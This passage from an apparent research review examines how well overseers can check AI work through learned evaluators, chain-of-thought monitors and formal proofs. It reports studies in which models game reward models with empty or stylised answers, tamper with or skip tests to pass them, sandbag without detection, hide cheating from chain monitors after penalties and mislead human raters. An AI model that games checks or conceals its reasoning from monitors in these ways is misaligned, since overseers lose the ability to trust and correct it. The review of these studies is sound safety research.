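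Under this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the attainable improvement by only about 41 percent. By the same rule, optimisation should stop once *K* passes ln *M*, because going further risks exploiting the evaluator's errors. In best-of-*n* selection, ten times as many comparisons therefore support choosing from about ten times as many answers.

Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so the assumption of independence is a strong one. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule on real networks. They trained evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. As in the 2022 study, a larger model stood in for people, so these figures do not reflect the disagreements and mistakes of human raters.

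A mechanical check has no counterpart to *M*. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, however strange. Its faults can also be exploited, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, but their number does not grow as proofs become less familiar.

### High process scores for wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested whether scoring every step leaves less room for error than scoring a whole answer. They used three open process reward models for mathematics, two from the Skywork family and one from Qwen. They first changed existing solutions or their questions, and recorded the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

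| Change | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both evaluators rightly ignored rewording. Qwen's evaluator usually detected mismatched numbers, so it was rewarding more than a mathematical tone. But it scored solutions almost as highly when there was no question, and Skywork's evaluator barely reacted to false assumptions.

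Tiwari and colleagues then used the evaluators as the only reward for training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition. With the smaller Skywork evaluator, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With Qwen's evaluator, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem.

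That result follows from how Qwen's evaluator combines its scores. It checks for the first wrong step, so it scores a solution by its weakest step. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step. The Skywork evaluator instead estimates the chance of eventual success, and with it the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had another model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the original model averaged 0.246 and the trained model 0.641. After rewording, the trained model's average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

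(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43 percent

The remaining 57 percent of the gain survived rewording, but it did not reflect greater correctness either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. Rewording ordinary solutions had hardly affected the larger Skywork model, but the researchers did not run that test on the smaller one, which may always have been more sensitive to style.

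The trained model was small and the problems were very hard, so it might have learned little from any reward. A stronger model could raise both its score and its accuracy. The experiment shows that a process score can approach its maximum even when the model's work doesn't improve.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for meaningless additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and the three evaluators differed in how vulnerable they were. On problems not used in the search, the most effective addition raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, and Qwen's did not rise appreciably. Yet Qwen's evaluator failed completely in training, so resistance to one kind of attack was a poor guide to resistance to another.

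### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge's task is easiest when it is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether a reply matches. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges could fail even at this. They noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's replies had shrunk to a few words with no answer in them, but the judge still marked them correct.

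The researchers then gave a range of judges ten replies with no content, some only a single character long. The table shows how often the judges accepted these replies to a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten empty replies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
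| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions reliably helped, perhaps because some judges were solving the question themselves instead of reading the reply.

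These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the two strongest already made few such errors. But even rare errors matter in training. If a judge accepts an empty reply 4 percent of the time and the model being trained solves only 2 percent of its problems, an empty reply earns twice as much reward on average as an honest attempt.

The last row shows that the fault can be repaired. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from real solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty replies on any of the five sets of questions, although those replies were not among the new examples. Retraining did not make them worse at ordinary judging. On 500 answers that people had also marked, the smaller retrained judge agreed with the human verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, which measures agreement beyond what chance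 alone would produce. If half the answers were right, the judge and the people would have agreed on 95 percent of the 500.

### Separating the evaluator from the text

Premise 4 combines two claims, that free text is hard to judge and that learned evaluators are unreliable. The empty replies support only the second, because they are easy to judge. If the correct answer to the clinic's question is 16, ordinary software can confirm that a single punctuation mark does not contain it. Developers use learned evaluators for such questions because correct answers come in many forms, such as "16", "sixteen doses" or "a third of the stock", and fixed rules reject some of them.

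*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) isolates the evaluator more cleanly by giving it formal proofs. Lean's pass-or-fail verdicts give a model in training little to learn from on hard problems, a difficulty Tan also had with Dafny. A learned evaluator could award partial credit, so the study tested whether existing models can at least tell a valid Lean proof from an invalid one. Each of its 250 pairs has one valid proof and one faulty attempt. The faults included a single wrong variable, a misleading comment defending a bad step, and a long, sophisticated argument that does not work. In a fifth of the pairs, the faulty attempt was Python code instead of a Lean proof.

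The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the valid proof a higher score in 70.1 percent of pairs when it scored each proof separately. When it saw both proofs together and had to choose correctly in both orders, it succeeded on 59.8 percent of pairs. Random guessing would succeed on 25 percent. Many models did little better than that, and models trained to write Lean proofs were among the worst. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B mostly chose whichever proof it read first, so it was correct 94.9 percent of the time when the valid proof came first but only 9.8 percent when it came second.

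Most of the models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote or edited the faulty attempts, which could have helped or hindered it as a judge. The failures come from using a trained model to check the proofs instead of Lean's kernel. Vague language cannot be the cause, because Lean can quickly check every pair of proofs. An overseer who has a language model read formal proofs, instead of running the checker, loses most of the benefit of formalization.

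Some difficulties with free text would remain even with a perfect evaluator. If a written solution says "so 16 doses are left" without showing how, a grader has to decide whether the omission is harmless or hides a gap, and competent graders can disagree. In Lean, the author has to supply enough detail for the kernel to check everything. The same reasoning can also be written in countless styles, so a model in training can vary its style without changing whether its reasoning is correct. Programs have style too, in their comments and variable names, but an interpreter ignores it.

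### Judging research proposals

Some judgements are hard in any form. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Nobody can test a proposal without doing the research, so the benchmark measures agreement with experienced researchers.

To produce the human judgements, researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement with other researchers was 53 percent before the discussion and 68 percent for revised judgements in which they had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on these pairs was 77 percent.

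The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on other tasks. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark cannot rank the models reliably.

The labels are opinions, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 machine learning proposals, but its labels also come from people, namely conference reviewers.

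Researchers disagree about which proposals are good, so the form of the text and the evaluator's training do not fully explain the difficulty of *TASTE*. Rewriting the proposals as code would not resolve this disagreement. The comparison in premise 4 cannot be made for work like this, because there is no program to check instead.

### Graders of written proofs

The strongest evidence for learned evaluators comes from mathematics written in ordinary language. Experts usually agree on whether a written proof is valid, so developers can train a grader on reliable labels.

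In November 2025, Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained with such a grader. Experts first scored written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score. A verifier can predict the right score while inventing faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real. They used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs.

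They also dealt with distribution shift. As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier's original training data no longer covered them. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof, kept the faults that repeated checks confirmed, and used the results to train the verifier further. The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A learned evaluator of free text can evidently guide training to this level without the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw.

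Automatic graders can agree with human experts more closely on a model's average score than on individual proofs. Thang Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that an automatic grader's average scores for different models on olympiad proofs correlated with human experts' scores at more than 0.9. Averages can hide errors, because a grader that is too generous to one proof and too strict with the next can still rank the models correctly. When the same researchers had models sort individual solutions into four grades, the best model matched the human grade only about half the time. A developer comparing two models can therefore rely on such a grader more safely than an overseer who has to accept or reject one proof.

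Learned evaluators are also more useful when they report a fault than when they report none. If an evaluator reports a division by zero in line 12 of a proof, the overseer can check that line. This is how AI models helped find the problems in the 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis. If the evaluator reports no faults, the overseer has nothing specific to check and must rely on the evaluator's record with similar proofs. In code, learned evaluators can even outperform a weak mechanical check. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, they caught more gaming than the withheld tests did.

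### Retraining evaluators on their own failures

Zhao and colleagues could repair their judge because they knew which replies had fooled it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model to help find failures that nobody had identified in advance. They used its scores to steer a second model towards clearly good replies that the reward model scored low, or clearly bad replies that it scored high. They did this for the 5 percent of training examples they expected to have the most influence, corrected the labels, and retrained the reward model.

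Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward model on two collections of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. It was more robust on average when they padded, misspelled or otherwise altered the test replies, and it did about as well as before on unaltered ones. Models trained with its scores also kept their quality. They present the method as something to combine with other defences, not as a complete solution.

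Retraining corrects the failures that a search happens to find, and further optimisation then searches the corrected evaluator for more. A high score on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence that an evaluator will withstand this repeated search. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that an evaluator's accuracy before training predicted its robustness poorly, and that random errors did less harm than systematic ones, which a model can learn to exploit. Developers who rely on a learned evaluator therefore need people to keep grading samples of the trained model's latest output, because earlier accuracy figures are least informative for that text.

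## What readers can find in a program and in a written chain

Two faulty lines make the clinic's sorting program drop repeated ages. The model may have overlooked equal ages, or it may have skipped them to save effort because the clinic's tests contained none. The code looks the same either way. Better tests may be enough if the model overlooked the case, but a model that skips whatever is untested needs watching on every task. Running the program can't show which happened, but if the model reasoned in writing before it produced the code, its chain may include a sentence such as "the tests have no repeated ages, so I can ignore them".

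The fifth premise of the case for programs is that a reader learns at least as much from a program as from a written chain. The obvious difficulty is that a program shows intentions only through their effects. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one model monitors another, and fewer have tested people.

### Why an incomplete chain can still be useful

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures monitorability by how accurately a monitor predicts a specified property of an agent's actions. The property can be harmless, such as whether the agent used a certain theorem. The result depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If a model reasons in French and the monitor reads only English, the monitor can't use the reasoning, however explicit it is.

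This is a weaker demand than faithfulness, which concerns whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, connect the two ideas by asking about one property at a time. Let *z* be the chain, *v* the property, and *R* everything that went on inside the model. The chain is faithful with respect to *v* if it contains all the information that helps to predict *v*, so that

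*I*(*R*; *v* | *z*) = 0

A chain can meet this condition for one property and fail it for most others. For example, the clinic's model might leave out how it chose its sorting method and misdescribe its loop, but its sentence about repeated ages would still reveal the shortcut.

A monitor can fail because the information is missing or because the monitor cannot interpret it. If another monitor succeeds, the information was present, but if every monitor fails, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

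*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in a chain. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so the model has to use the text as working memory for any calculation with enough consecutive steps. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to.

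In training, developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final result rather than the chain, so the model has no direct incentive to make its chain look innocent. It does have that incentive for final replies and program comments, because developers reward those for looking good.

Arav Dhoot tested the first reason in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). The paper repeats an earlier study of Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models from six families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions that it could normally get right, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints gave the option directly, while complex hints required a calculation, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, which add up to 26, and dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

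All 11 models followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than they would have picked the same options by chance. The excess over chance ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints it was at most 5 points, and models that followed such a hint usually worked it out in the written chain. These results are consistent with the idea that hard reasoning has to appear in the chain, but the models may also have been less willing to follow a hint that took effort. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

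Dhoot also measured how much each model needed its chain by subtracting its accuracy when answering immediately from its accuracy when writing first. Most of the models needed to write to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, they can do more without writing anything down. Even on tasks that the models could do silently, they left the hint out of their chains less than 30 percent of the time. But because they don't need to write the hint down to do these tasks, training can more easily stop them from disclosing it.

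### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Baker and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in March 2025, while OpenAI was training what was then its most capable reasoning model. The model worked on code repositories and earned a reward when all the tests passed. In one case, it noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real solution would be hard. It then considered making a verification function always return true. A reader of the finished code would see a function that returns true, and a reader of the chain could also see why the model considered writing it that way.

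During this run, the model discovered two ways to pass tests without doing the work, and both spread to almost every task. One ended the test run before all the tests had finished, and the other made the testing software skip tests. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for such behaviour. They gave one copy only the model's actions (its code, tool use and final output) and gave another copy the chain as well.

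| What the monitor saw | Caught early exits | Caught skipped tests | Caught overall | Alarms that matched either trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and chain | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates the accuracy of both monitors, because some of the other alarms concerned real cheating of a different kind.

This is strong evidence that a chain helps a monitor, but weaker evidence against programs than it first appears. To score the monitors, Baker and colleagues needed a reliable list of the cheating attempts, and they made it by searching the model's code for telltale strings, so every attempt on the list had left evidence in the code. A fixed rule found that evidence easily once people knew what to look for, but GPT-4o missed 40 percent of the attempts when it read the code without the chain. The chain's advantage was that it could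 reveal a trick nobody had listed yet. The researchers used the monitor's alarms this way, to find and repair faults in the training tasks while the run continued.

The experiment also compared code plus text with code alone, but it did not test whether a written chain alone is better than a program alone.

Guan and colleagues made that comparison later in 2025. Their monitors saw only the chain, only the actions, or everything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the results of 13 evaluations covering 24 task settings, which fall into three types:

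- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's input and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For instance, they add a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms.
- In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of them in the model's output. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer, all based on relativity.
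- In an outcome test, the researchers can establish independently what the model did. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

The researchers scored monitors by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 90 percent of cheating and clears 80 percent of honest work scores 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Simple accuracy would be misleading because models cheat at different rates. If a model cheats once in a hundred tasks, a monitor that flags nothing is 99 percent accurate.

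Intervention tests need an adjustment, because nobody can see whether a hint caused any single answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options when it has no hint, and so picks the hinted option 25 percent of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 percent of the time. From these totals, the researchers can be sure that the hint was responsible for at least this share of the hinted answers:

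(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71 percent

The true share is 94 percent, but the totals alone are not enough to show that. A monitor therefore gets the maximum score for finding true cases if it flags at least 71 percent of the hinted answers.

Monitors that saw only the chain, and not the program, tool calls or final answer, did much better overall than monitors that saw only the actions. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer chains were easier to monitor. Developers could often get similar ability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, though this took more computation. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, mainly through what it then wrote in its chain, which revealed more than its direct answers.

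The advantage did not extend to every task. In one set, the model lacked a tool or a piece of information, and it misbehaved if it claimed to have finished anyway. Monitors missed many of these false claims, probably because making one takes no planning. They were also bad at detecting when a model sided with a user in a personal dispute because the user was the one telling the story. A mechanical check could easily settle the first kind of case, since a missing file or a failed tool call leaves a record, but it would not help with the second.

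All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read other OpenAI models' chains more easily than competitors' chains. The test settings were also partly artificial. Still, the results contradict the fifth premise when an overseer wants to know why a model acted as it did. The chain was usually the better single source for that, though an overseer should use both sources when they are available.

### Visible and internal reasoning

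Many overseers never see a model's internal chain of reasoning. Guan and colleagues had to exclude the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series from their comparison because Google and Anthropic offered outside users only summaries. An outsider can ask such a model to explain its steps in its reply, but the model writes that explanation for a reader.

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares internal and visible reasoning in six reasoning models. The two kinds of text differed in how much checking, backtracking and self-talk they contained. For some models, one or two such features were enough to tell them apart more than 90 percent of the time.

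In one experiment, models that knew they were being monitored tried to underperform on purpose without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47 percent of the time when its reasoning was in the visible reply and 8 percent when it was in the internal chain. Results that favour written chains therefore apply to the internal chain and not to the explanation a model writes for its user, which is the only free text most customers receive.

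The same caution applies to a program's comments and variable names, which a model also writes for possible readers. The monitor that accepted "backward compatibility" as an explanation for code written to satisfy a corrupted test relied on this kind of text. A reader can ignore the comments and study the instructions to find out what a program does, but a visible explanation has no underlying instructions to study.

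### How far models can control their chains

A chain is better evidence if the model cannot easily shape it. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether models can do this. Researchers added an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing it entirely in lowercase, to more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks and measured how often the models followed it in their chains.

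The 13 models followed the style instruction between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often wrote in their chains that they were failing to follow it, but did not correct themselves. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, the score fell to less than a tenth of its starting value during training. Following a style instruction is only a stand-in for hiding a plan, so the test could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to hide one.

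Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Forkast, a news site, reports that it scored 60.9 percent on this kind of control, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some developers' models may never have had such low control. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, has more control over its chain than any current model.

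OpenAI disclosed that monitorability fell substantially from GPT-5.6 to Astra, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. OpenAI's safety overview of the model concludes that models of this class could evade the company's chain monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding rests largely on tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade them. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

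The cause is disputed. Forkast links the change to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more processing internally before it writes. That would weaken the argument from necessity, which assumes that long reasoning has to pass through text. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall to the models' greater intelligence and not to changes in architecture. Either explanation is bad for overseers who rely on chains, because developers have strong commercial reasons to pursue both recurrent depth and greater intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 request that developers measure and report monitorability. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it did not say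 how it would define that limit.

An interpreter runs the program as written, even when the model does not show some of its reasoning. As models write down less of their reasoning, the program therefore makes up a larger share of the evidence available to an overseer.

### How training can spoil a chain

If monitors can detect bad intentions in chains, developers may be tempted to penalise those intentions during training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. The model could edit the tests, although it had been told not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they restored the original tests. A monitor read only the chain.

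Without a penalty for chains that set off the monitor, the model cheated more and more during training, but so openly that by halfway through the monitor caught nearly every case. With the penalty, the model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it because the chains had come to read like ordinary planning.

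The penalty only helped briefly, early in training, without causing harm. Developers could stop at that point if they knew when the model began to hide its intentions. In this experiment they could tell, because restoring the tests exposed the cheating. Without such a check, developers depend on the monitor, and if it flags nothing, the model could have stopped cheating or could still be cheating without mentioning it.

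Google found the same effect after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well in one training run. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the chains during training, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheating that the chain did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

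To illustrate how misleading the chains had become, suppose the number of cheating solutions rose in proportion to those features, from 100 to 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the chain | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned in the chain | 11 | 46 |

Cheating had risen by a quarter, and unmentioned cheating had roughly quadrupled, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run at Google, the part of training that scored the model no longer had access to its reasoning. The model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

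A reward on a chain has this effect only when the text that earns it cannot also be an honest record of the work that earns the reward for the result. The model then has to give up one of the rewards or write text that doesn't match its reasoning.

| Reward or penalty on the chain | Can an honest chain earn full marks? | Expected effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for mentioning shortcuts, while shortcuts still raise the test score | No | Worse |
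| Strict length limit on a task with many steps to record | No | Worse |
| Reward for writing in capital letters | Yes | Little change |
| Reward for correct steps that lead to the right answer | Yes, and it helps with the task | Little change or better |

Training experiments on two tasks, one involving planted weaknesses in code and the other a running record of coin flips, matched this account's predictions. The conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier studies applied training pressure to written chains and saw no damage.

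The last row describes an ideal process reward model. When a model exploits the errors of a real reward model, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, it is again rewarded for how its text looks. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some training that rewards only results, so that models can reason freely.

Leaving the chain out of the reward reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the same network writes the chain and the reply. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the reply to look good can therefore affect the chain too. Fixing only the faults that a chain monitor reveals can have a similar effect, because the tricks that remain are the ones that models do not write about.

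So far, ordinary training seems to have done limited harm to monitorability. Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose at first and then stayed broadly steady, with a considerable dip in the middle of one run. They also penalised a model for discussing three topics, and monitorability declined in only one of their 13 evaluations. Penalising a few topics may therefore have little effect on monitorability elsewhere, although they suspect that the three topics rarely came up during training. Both results predate Astra.

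Using a chain to decide what to reward makes it worse evidence of what the model intends, so developers have to weigh one use against the other. If they penalise a chain for mentioning that the program contains a table of stored answers, the model can delete that sentence without changing what the program does. If they instead penalise the program for containing the table, the model may disguise it, but the answers still have to be somewhere in the code for the program to print them.

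### People as readers

People also misjudge text and code, and training a model can make them worse at judging its work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, measured this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people approve of. People judged a model's work from before and after this training. In one task the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and in the other it wrote programs. The judges had three to ten minutes for each item.

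On both tasks, the training made the models more convincing but no more often correct. The rate at which judges accepted wrong work rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The trained model's arguments cited cherry-picked or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones passed the judges' own tests more often.

Writing the work as code therefore did not protect people who had only a few minutes and their own tests. The smaller rise for programs does not show that code is safer to read, because the tasks, models and judges differed. But the researchers used a fuller set of tests to establish which programs were wrong, and any judge with those tests could have rejected the faulty programs in seconds. The only comparable resource for the reading questions was an answer key.

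Training can also make text easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI worked with school-level math problems and written solutions. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, people with little time became worse at checking its solutions. They then trained three models in repeated rounds:

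1. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. A "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle began again. Over the rounds, it became harder to fool. People became less accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions but more accurate at checking the helpful model's, although nobody had trained the models on human judgements of clarity. However, the helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

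Both studies put their judges under time pressure and used models that are now old. A more recent study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, was published in August 2025 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It was small, covering 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests about 38 percent of the time. When METR's researchers reviewed passing solutions by hand, they found none ready to merge into the project. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. Careful readers can evidently find faults in a program that its tests do not cover, but they need time and knowledge of the project.

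*Echoes of AI* (2025), by Markus Borg, Dave Hewett and colleagues, reports a more favourable result. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others, who did not know the code, then extended it without AI. They took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with code written without AI, and the quality of their work was similar. The participants who used the assistant had directed it and reviewed its suggestions as they went, so the result applies to code that a person has already worked through and is weak evidence about code from agents that work alone for hours.

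People who accept code without working through it can lose track of what it does. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill an overseer of code needs most. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it do the whole task.

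The quiz measured understanding of the library rather than the ability to review a stranger's program, but it is still relevant to the fifth premise. The argument for programs as a source of knowledge depends on readers being able to follow them, and fewer engineers may have that ability if they let models write most of their code.

This difficulty also arises in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A proof-checking kernel can confirm that a 17-million-line proof is valid before anyone has understood it, and models also write ordinary papers faster than researchers can absorb them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded with experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee states that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit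 at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. By November 2026, the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice the conference's recent number.

The video requirement tests whether authors understand their work. A committee could machine-check every formal proof it received and still not know whether any author could explain why the theorem is true, answer a question about it, or notice that it was the wrong theorem to prove.

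## What formal guarantees cannot cover

The clinic's sorting program is unusually well suited to formal proof because two short conditions capture everything it has to do, and the only information it needs about the world is a list of ages. The sixth premise of the case for programs is that the tasks that matter can be put in this form too. One limit is mathematical, since no checker can determine for every program whether it meets its specification. The physical world and the vagueness of many human aims impose limits that matter more in practice.

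### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral thesis. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, such as putting every list in order, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.

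The proof shows that any such procedure would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker called `sorts_correctly` could examine any program and always give the right verdict. To find out whether some program `a` stops on an input `i`, a programmer could write this:

```python
def t(items):
    a(i)
    return sort(items)
```

`t` sorts its list if `a` stops and never returns anything if `a` runs forever, so `t` is a correct sorting program exactly when `a` stops. We could therefore use `sorts_correctly` on `t` to determine whether `a` stops, without running either program. Turing proved that no procedure can do this in every case, so `sorts_correctly` cannot exist. To prove the same for another behavioural property, we replace `sort` with a program that has that property. If programs that never stop already have the property, we use its opposite in the proof.

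Even a short, harmless-looking program can be very hard to check. Suppose `a` searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Deciding whether `t` sorts lists would then require settling Goldbach's conjecture, a claim from 1742 that no such number exists.

Rice's theorem implies that an automatic checker that never makes a mistake must leave some programs without a verdict. It does not rule out a proof for any particular program, and Dafny and Lean can both verify the clinic's program. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the theorem to highly general AI systems and concludes that no algorithm can certify their safety infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time.

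Real computers have finite memories, so a checker could in principle try every state, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time, since no procedure can settle such questions for all finite systems. Similarly, no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that rewrites its own code and is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

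### Refusing programs that lack a proof

An overseer can require each program to come with a proof, as in George Necula's proof-carrying code, instead of judging every program. Software can always check whether a proof is valid, and the overseer can refuse any program without a valid one.

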